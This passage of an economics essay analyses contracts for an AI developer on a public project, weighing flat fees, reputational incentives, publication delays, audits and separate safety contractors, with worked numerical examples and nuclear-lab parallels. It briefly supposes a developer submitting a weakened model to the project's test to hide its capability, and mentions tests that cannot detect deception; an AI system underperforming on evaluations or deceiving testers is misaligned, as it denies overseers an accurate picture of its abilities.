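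Los Alamos and Livermore designed the nuclear explosives, while Sandia did much of the engineering that kept them from going off by accident. Sandia's engineers could build careers on preventing accidents without giving up credit for a more powerful bomb. This division resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to give the hard-to-measure task to a separate group.

Sandia's record can't show whether the lack of a fee made its workplace safer. Sandia did far less work with plutonium than Los Alamos, so fewer radiation accidents would prove little. AT&T also brought habits from building telephone equipment to last for decades, and it might have kept them even if it had been paid a generous fee.

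### Who would work for a dollar

A very small fee doesn't guarantee care, because Los Alamos had serious lapses under one. Nor does a larger fee tied to results, even when part of it rewards safety. These cases can't show how much the fee mattered, because there are only three organisations and the government chose them for their particular strengths.

Secrecy makes the comparison harder. It left outsiders with less to reward, so DuPont and AT&T had less reason to seek attention than an AI developer whose client publishes benchmark scores. It also hid accidents, as the Savannah River memo showed. Hanford's wartime record may look better than that of Los Alamos partly because Hanford was not the subject of 40 critical reports, as Los Alamos was.

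The greatest difference from AI is that DuPont and AT&T made their money from other work. No customer bought nylon or telephone service because of the company's weapons work. A frontier AI developer would do almost exactly the same work for the government as for everyone else, so each success would help sell its other work. The University of California is a closer parallel, since the science at Los Alamos added to the kind of reputation a university wants. It is also the contractor with the best-documented neglect, although that may be because auditors examined it so closely and because small mistakes with plutonium are so dangerous.

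The low fees also affected which organisations would take the work. A company may accept a one-dollar fee because it feels a duty to help, or because it expects a much larger reward from someone else. DuPont let the government keep the patents and left the business when the war ended, which is good evidence that it acted from duty. An AI developer that offered to work for a dollar but kept its patents and planned to sell similar models afterwards would give no such evidence.

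## Which contract terms can offset reputation

A contractor responds to the total reward for a result, whoever provides it. Gibbons and Murphy concluded that the best contract takes the incentive from reputation as given and adjusts the incentive from pay until the total reaches the level the employer wants. Suppose an employer wants a manager to gain 80 cents from each extra dollar of output. If the manager's reputation already brings him 50 cents, the contract should add 30. Close to retirement, when reputation brings him only 10 cents, it should add 70. If reputation brought him a full dollar, the contract should reduce his pay by 20 cents for each extra dollar of output.

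A flat fee does not vary with performance, so it leaves the whole implicit incentive from reputation in place. To cancel the reputational gain from a better benchmark score, a project would have to lower the developer's fee as the score rises.

That correction works only for results that a contract can mention. *Real Incentive Effects of Soft Information* (Christensen, Frimor and Sabac, 2020) distinguishes hard information, which a court can verify, from soft information, which people can observe but a court cannot verify. If outsiders judge a manager only by hard information, the employer can cancel the effect of career concerns by changing what it pays for the same results. If they also use soft information, the employer may be able to cancel only part of it. A benchmark score can be hard information, while investors' impressions of a demonstration and former colleagues' comments about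 a researcher are soft. Christensen and colleagues warn that publishing more soft information without more hard information makes these implicit incentives harder to control.

### The best fee for a developer with two tasks

Kaarbøe and Olsen worked out the best fee when a contract can reward only one of two competing tasks. For an AI developer, the rewarded task is capability. Let *f* be what one more unit of capability effort is worth to the project, and *g* what one more unit of safety effort is worth. The fee changes by α for each unit of capability, so the developer's total return on capability is *R*ₐ + α, while its return on safety stays at *R*ₛ.

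Suppose the project raises α slightly. Capability effort rises, and for each extra unit of it safety effort falls by *k* units. An extra unit of capability effort is worth *f* and costs the developer *R*ₐ + α, because the developer works until cost equals return. A lost unit of safety effort was worth *g* and cost *R*ₛ. The project should therefore stop raising α when

*f* − (*R*ₐ + α) = *k*(*g* − *R*ₛ)

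which gives the best slope:

α = *f* − *R*ₐ + *k*(*R*ₛ − *g*)

The term *f* − *R*ₐ is Gibbons and Murphy's correction, which makes the total reward for capability match its value. The rest adjusts for the hidden task. If outsiders reward safety less than it is worth to the project, the fee for capability should be even lower, especially if the tasks compete strongly.

In the earlier example, *k* is 0.5, *R*ₐ is 1 and *R*ₛ is 0.6. If capability is worth 1 to the project and safety is worth 1.5, the best slope is −0.45. The joint surplus in the table is the value of the work minus the cost of the developer's effort.

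| Terms | Capability effort | Safety effort | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.63 |
| Fee that falls by 0.45 per unit of capability | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.76 |
| Ideal effort on both tasks | 0.33 | 1.33 | 1.17 |

The falling fee brings capability effort down to its ideal level, but safety effort reaches less than a third of its ideal level. It falls short by 0.9, the difference between what a unit of safety effort is worth to the project (1.5) and what it earns the developer (0.6). The fee makes safety work less burdensome by reducing the capability work that competes with it, but it doesn't raise what the developer earns from safety. Even if the project drove capability effort down to zero, safety effort would only reach 0.6, because the burden of any further effort would exceed what it earned the developer.

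This conclusion depends on how much people will work without reward. In Kaarbøe and Olsen's model, developers dislike every hour of work, so one that earned nothing for either task would do no work. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, it would still do some work willingly and divide its time according to the project's instructions. Removing the outside reward for capability would therefore help most with researchers who already wanted to do careful safety work.

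The size of the reputational reward for capability doesn't affect the joint surplus if the project can choose any slope. If *R*ₐ were 3 instead of 1, the best slope would be −2.45, and the developer would divide its effort exactly as before. A large reputational reward is a problem only because projects can't easily impose large penalties.

A flat fee is right when the formula gives a slope of zero, which happens if outsiders reward each task at exactly its value to the project. The slope is also close to zero if the tasks are nearly interchangeable, equally valuable and equally rewarded by outsiders. Kaarbøe and Olsen take this second case from earlier work on government agencies with fixed budgets, and they consider its assumptions strong. Outsiders don't seem to reward an AI developer's tasks equally.

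If *R*ₛ fell below about 0.35 in the example, the best contract in the model would give up on safety and reward capability at its full value. This is because the model adds the values of the two tasks, so high capability can make up for a lack of safety work. A project that considered a highly capable AI system worthless without safety work would have to find another way to reward safety.

### Why a penalty for success is hard to use

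A public project would struggle to explain why it paid a developer less for building a better model. The project also wants capability, and the more it values capability, the weaker the case for a penalty. If a unit of capability were worth 1.4 in the example instead of 1, the best slope would be −0.05, which is almost a flat fee.

The developer may also refuse the penalty or be unable to pay it. The project can raise the fixed part of the fee so that the developer earns as much on average, but only up to the legal ceiling. On the earlier figures, a result that added 1 percent to OpenAI's value would bring its shareholders $12.5 billion. Taking back 45 percent of that would mean deducting $5.6 billion, while the largest fixed fee on a $10 billion project is $1.5 billion. If half of the gain came from sales that the project would own, the deduction would still be $2.8 billion.

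A developer could also avoid the penalty by hiding how good its model is. It might submit a weak version for the project's test, collect the higher fee, and finish the better version after the contract ends. The project would then know less about what the model can do, which is dangerous in itself.

If a project can't penalize capability, it could pay a bonus for a verifiable safety result. But *Robust Contracting with Career Concerns* (Gan and Li, 2026) shows that the effect of a bonus can depend on what outsiders expect. Suppose half of all developers are talented at safety work. A developer that makes no effort passes an inspection half the time, whatever its talent. With effort, a talented developer passes 90 percent of the time and an untalented one 60 percent. The effort costs $15 million and raises the average chance of passing by 25 percentage points, so without reputational incentives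 the bonus would have to be $60 million to justify the effort.

If outsiders expect effort, they put the chance that a developer is talented at 60 percent after a pass and 20 percent after a failure. If being known as talented is worth $100 million, passing raises the value of the developer's reputation by $40 million, and a $20 million bonus is enough to induce effort. But if outsiders expect no effort, they learn nothing about talent from the inspection. Passing then adds nothing to the developer's reputation, and the $20 million bonus alone is too small, so the developer makes no effort, as outsiders expected.

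Gan and Li's solution is to privately offer similar workers different bonuses, here from $20 million to $60 million. Those with the largest bonuses will work whatever outsiders think. Outsiders know this, so they take everyone's results more seriously, and the smaller bonuses are then enough to make the others work too. However, a public project would probably hire only one or two developers and might have to publish their contracts. If outsiders can see each contract, the employer has to pay everyone the full $60 million. The problem these bonuses solve doesn't arise in Kaarbøe and Olsen's model, where effort adds to ability and a result is equally informative whether or not the developer tried.

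A contract can even create a reputational reward. *Mixed up?* (Koch and Peyrache, 2006) models a worker who learns useful skills only if he makes an effort, and whose contract outsiders can see. If the bonus is large enough to guarantee effort, outsiders know he has learned the skills and later pay him the same whatever his result. If the bonus is small enough that he might have shirked, a good result proves he learned the skills and raises his later pay. An employer may therefore prefer the smaller bonus and let reputation provide the rest of the incentive.

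An AI project might want to reduce the reputational reward for a high model score. If everyone knew that the developer's staff would learn the newest training methods however well the model scored, the developer wouldn't need a high score to prove that they had. This would weaken the reward for showing new skills, but not the reward for showing talent that outsiders were already unsure about.

### Announcements, credit and delay

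A project can also reduce the outside reward for capability, rather than offset it, by controlling what outsiders learn. The contract could give the project the sole right to announce results, which would let it say only that the model had met its requirements. Dewatripont and colleagues show that such coarse news weakens the incentive to work, provided that better results always indicate both more talent and more effort. But as with their pass-or-fail exam, it can strengthen the incentive for a developer just below the required level.

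The project could also publish other evidence of the developer's ability. If outsiders already have good independent evidence of talent, they learn less from the next result. In the example with an ability variance of 4 and a noise variance of 1, the reputational return was 0.72. It would fall to 0.40 if outsiders also had a separate measure of ability, with a noise variance of 1, that the developer couldn't influence. Information that explains luck would instead strengthen the incentive. For example, if the project published how much of a score came from the extra computers, outsiders could judge the developer's own contribution more accurately.

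The project would want that stronger incentive for safety, so it should publish whatever helps outsiders interpret the safety record, such as how difficult the model was to test. It should be careful about publishing the number of faults the developer found. In another of Dewatripont and colleagues' examples, a worker operates a machine, and outsiders see only how worn it is afterwards. More work causes more wear, which outsiders take for a lack of talent, so the worker uses the machine less. Similarly, a developer that searches harder for faults will find more of them. If outsiders take a long list of faults as a sign of poor work, publishing one would discourage developers from searching.

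The contract could also credit results to the project without naming the developer. Outsiders would then find it harder to tell whose ability a good result reflected, particularly if several companies had contributed. This would be hard to maintain, because the identity of a government's AI contractor is unlikely to stay secret and its staff would talk. Anonymity would also protect a careless developer. The project could avoid that by naming developers in its safety reports but not in its capability announcements, although outsiders would still guess who had built the model.

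Delaying publication is less drastic than permanent secrecy. Holding back a result for five years instead of one reduced the reputational return in the earlier example from 0.72 to 0.47. The return would fall further if outsiders had meanwhile learned about the developer from other work, to about 0.18 with two newer results of the same quality and unchanged ability. The contract would have to fix the publication date in advance, or the developer would lobby for a convenient one. However, the public and other governments would learn five years late what AI systems can do, and rumours could move the developer's share price long before the official announcement.

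A project that hires several developers also has to decide whether outsiders should see their results side by side. In *Rating Multiple Agents with Career Concerns*, Yildirim (2026) studies an employer that designs ratings for workers with similar talents. When a worker's colleague does well, outsiders think better of that worker's talent too. But they also become more likely to attribute the worker's own good result to talent they already expected, so extra effort changes their opinion less. Workers can therefore rely partly on one another's reputations, and each makes less effort when outsiders see everyone's results than when they see only that worker's.

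The employer in Yildirim's model wants as much effort as possible, so it prefers confidential ratings, with each worker's rating shown only to the people who might hire that worker. The workers prefer public ratings because their average pay is the same either way and public ratings give them less incentive to work hard.

An AI project could apply this differently to its two tasks. It could publish all capability results together to weaken the incentive for capability work, and rate each developer's safety work confidentially to strengthen the incentive for safety work. The model doesn't establish that this would work, since each of its workers has only one task. If the developers' capability results reflected shared luck more than shared talent, comparing them would strengthen the incentive for capability work instead. The same investors and governments also deal with all the large AI companies,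 so a rating meant for one audience might soon reach the rest.

### Limits on outside work

A contract can also forbid the activities through which a developer turns results into reputation, such as entering the project's model on public leaderboards, demonstrating it to investors or using the developer's best staff to build a rival model at the same time. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that an employer can ban an outside activity more easily than limit it. For example, an office can forbid personal phone calls but would struggle to hold them to 2 percent of the working day.

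They find that employers should ban more side activities when pay depends less on results. Suppose preparing demonstrations for investors is worth $12,000 to the developer on the first day and $1,000 less each day after. Under a flat fee, the developer would spend 12 days on them and gain $78,000. If each day of project work is worth $8,000 to the project, those 12 days would have produced $96,000, so the project should ban the demonstrations. If the developer instead earned $6,000 for each day of project work, it would stop the demonstrations after six days. It would gain $57,000 from them, more than the $48,000 the project would lose, so the project should allow them.

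A flat contract needs stricter limits on the developer's activities than one with incentive pay. Even a valuable activity can be worth banning if it draws too much of the developer's time.

Such limits are harder to impose on a company than on an employee. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that this may be one reason firms employ people directly when their work is hard to measure. An AI developer has its own customers and products, and it won't agree to neglect them for a fee of 15 percent. It might agree to assign a separate group of researchers to the project, but they would later take what they had learned back to its commercial work. DuPont accepted a stricter limit, but it earned its money from other business.

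A ban on outside activities also doesn't remove the reward for doing the project's own work well. The developer gains if outsiders hear that the model is excellent, even if it never mentions the model to an investor.

### Renewal and longer contracts

The threat of losing the next contract can deter carelessness only if renewal is worth a lot to the developer. In the earlier example, moving staff from safety to capability earned OpenAI's shareholders an average of $625 million when the project owned the model. If neglecting safety raised the chance of losing the next contract by 20 percentage points, renewal would have to be worth more than about $3.1 billion to deter it, which is twice the largest fixed fee on a $10 billion project.

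Renewal could be worth that much under Forethought's proposed halt, because the project would be the only place to train a frontier model. But competing developers would lose their skills and staff if they couldn't train such models, and the government might soon have nobody else to hire. The developer would then have little reason to fear losing the contract. Even with other bidders available, the government took about five years after the plutonium incident at Los Alamos to decline to extend the lab operator's contract.

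The project also has to choose carefully what counts as a good safety record. If it renewed the contract because the developer had reported few faults, the developer would report fewer. It would do better to consider how quickly the developer reported each fault and whether the repair worked.

Christensen and colleagues describe another way to reward soft information, which is to sign a long contract and renegotiate it halfway. Suppose a two-phase contract promises $100 million if the model passes an independent safety test at the end of the second phase. After the first phase, the project's engineers and the developer both know how careful the early work was, though neither could prove it in court. They expect an 80 percent chance of passing if the work was careful and a 50 percent chance if it was careless.

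The two sides may then agree to replace the risky bonus with a fixed payment. A careful developer won't accept less than about $80 million, because the original promise is worth that much to it. A careless one would settle for $50 million. Careful work in the first phase therefore earns the developer $30 million more, although the contract never mentioned it. With two separate contracts, the developer would have had no promise to bargain with.

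This method can reward only care that improves the later test result. If the final test can't detect deception, a thorough search for deception won't raise the expected bonus. The method also can't cancel a reward for soft evidence of capability that goes beyond anything the project will later measure. According to Christensen and colleagues, career concerns lose their effect on total incentives when soft information reveals nothing about ability beyond what helps predict measurable results. That condition is hard to meet in a field where investors are guessing how good a company will be in the late 2030s.

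### Audits that make safety visible

Most of these terms reduce the reward for capability, but an independent audit can raise the reward for safety, which the negative fee did not do adequately. The contract could require the developer to let auditors watch its safety testing, read its internal reports and question its staff, and could require the auditors to publish their findings.

The table compares an audit with secrecy under a flat fee, using the same costs and values as before. Secrecy is assumed to halve a reputational return, and an audit is assumed to raise the return on safety from 0.6 to 1.

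| What outsiders see | *R*ₐ | *R*ₛ | Capability effort | Safety effort | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 0.6 | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.63 |
| Less about capability | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Less about everything | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.44 |
| More about safety | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

An audit of this strength does better than the best negative slope and leaves the fee flat. General secrecy does worse than no change. It weakens the rewards for care and capability equally, which halves both kinds of effort. A project that kept everything confidential could therefore end up with less safety work than one that let the developer publicize its results. Hiding capability results and adding the audit would overcorrect, because *R*ₐ would be 0.5 and *R*ₛ would be 1, and the developer would do no capability work.

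An audit may also directly weaken the incentive to work on capability. If the safety record met two demanding conditions, being as precise as a benchmark and revealing the same ability, it would have the same effect as the separate measure of ability described above. The return on capability would fall from 0.72 to 0.40, and the return on safety would rise from zero to 0.40.

Once an auditor can grade safety work to a standard a court will accept, the project could also pay for a good grade. In the example, an explicit reward of 0.9 for safety would make up the difference between *R*ₛ and *g*, and both kinds of effort would reach their ideal levels. But the contract would no longer be flat, and the developer would concentrate on whatever the auditor graded. The original problem would then recur within the safety work, as well-documented tests crowded out open-ended search. The heart surgeons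 who turned away sick patients also show that people can improve a grade without improving what it is meant to measure.

Auditors also have career concerns. If the developer chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor could lose its next client by writing a severe report, so the project should hire the auditor instead. The project would still depend on people who understand frontier models, many of whom have worked for the developers or might like to.

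### A separate safety contractor

A project could instead give the safety work to another company. Kaarbøe and Olsen compare two agents who share both tasks with two specialists. If the employer could observe effort and pay for it directly, sharing would be better, because each extra hour a person spends on one task is harder than the last, and dividing their time between two tasks makes the work easier. When the employer can't observe effort, the specialists' stronger career concerns can outweigh this advantage. Outsiders have fewer other results to judge a safety specialist by, so they give more weight to its safety record, and *R*ₛ rises.

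Suppose two developers both work on capability and safety under flat fees, with the same numbers as before. Together they provide 1.87 units of capability effort and 0.27 of safety effort, for a joint surplus of 1.25. If one did all the capability work and the other all the safety work, they would provide 1 unit of capability effort and 0.6 of safety effort, for a slightly lower surplus of 1.22. But if specializing raised the return on safety from 0.6 to 0.8, safety effort would rise to 0.8 and the surplus to 1.38. If safety were worth more to the project than in this example, specializing would be better whether or not it raised that return.

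Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend making only one agent responsible for each task, but for a different reason. If two agents earn a bonus for the same result, both bear the risk that bad luck will spoil it. That reason doesn't apply under a flat fee, so the case for a separate safety contractor depends on the contractor's undivided attention and reputation.

The arrangement wrongly assumes that the safety contractor can do its job without the developer's help. The contractor would need the newest version of the model, records of how the developer trained it, and time from the people who know it best. A developer under pressure to finish could be slow to provide all three. The contract can require access, but a court would find it hard to tell whether the developer was reluctant to help or just busy. The safety contractor might also exaggerate dangers to look vigilant, and the developer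 might stop looking for dangers because someone else was responsible for them.

### What suppressing prestige would cost

The main argument against these limits on publicity is that prestige gives people on a flat fee a reason to make an effort. It may also be part of why able researchers would take a government contract.

In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), Stern tested whether scientists accept lower pay for a chance to do science. Comparing salaries across scientists could hide this tradeoff, because the best scientists may receive both higher pay and more scientific freedom. Stern therefore compared several job offers made to each postdoctoral biologist in a sample. Offers that involved more science came with lower pay. This also held for jobs outside universities, but the result depended on comparing offers made to the same researcher.

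The finding doesn't show whether the biologists valued the research itself, the prestige or better job prospects later. A ban on publishing would remove most of the prestige and the career benefit, but researchers might still enjoy the work.

A well-funded project could afford the extra salaries. If 200 researchers each wanted another $80,000 a year to give up publishing, the total would be $16 million a year, a small part of a $2 billion budget, and under cost reimbursement the project would pay it anyway. The greater risk is that some of the best people would refuse at any salary the project could defend in public. They might include safety researchers, many of whom presumably want others to use what they discover.

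The loss of effort could matter more. In the example where the project hid capability results, capability effort fell from 0.93 to 0.27. That was close to the ideal only because the project valued safety so much more than capability. A government that feared falling behind a rival country might consider that drop a disaster. Fewer developers might also be willing to bid, because a company that could earn neither a large fee nor a reputation would have little reason to interrupt its own work.

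Secrecy can also hide safety failures from the public, as it did at Savannah River. Restrictions on announcing capability results would need an explicit exception for safety problems that protects individual employees as well as the company. Otherwise, a developer could cite its confidentiality clause to justify not disclosing a failure.

A project could restrict the company's publicity more tightly than its researchers'. Owners gain the most from a spectacular result, and they need investors to hear of it. Researchers depend more on their colleagues' opinions, so the project could let them publish their methods under their own names after a delay, while forbidding the company to advertise the model's scores. This would not fully separate the two, because famous researchers help a company recruit and raise money. But it would preserve much of what attracts able people to the work, and it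 would take more of the reward away from the people who decide how many staff work on safety.
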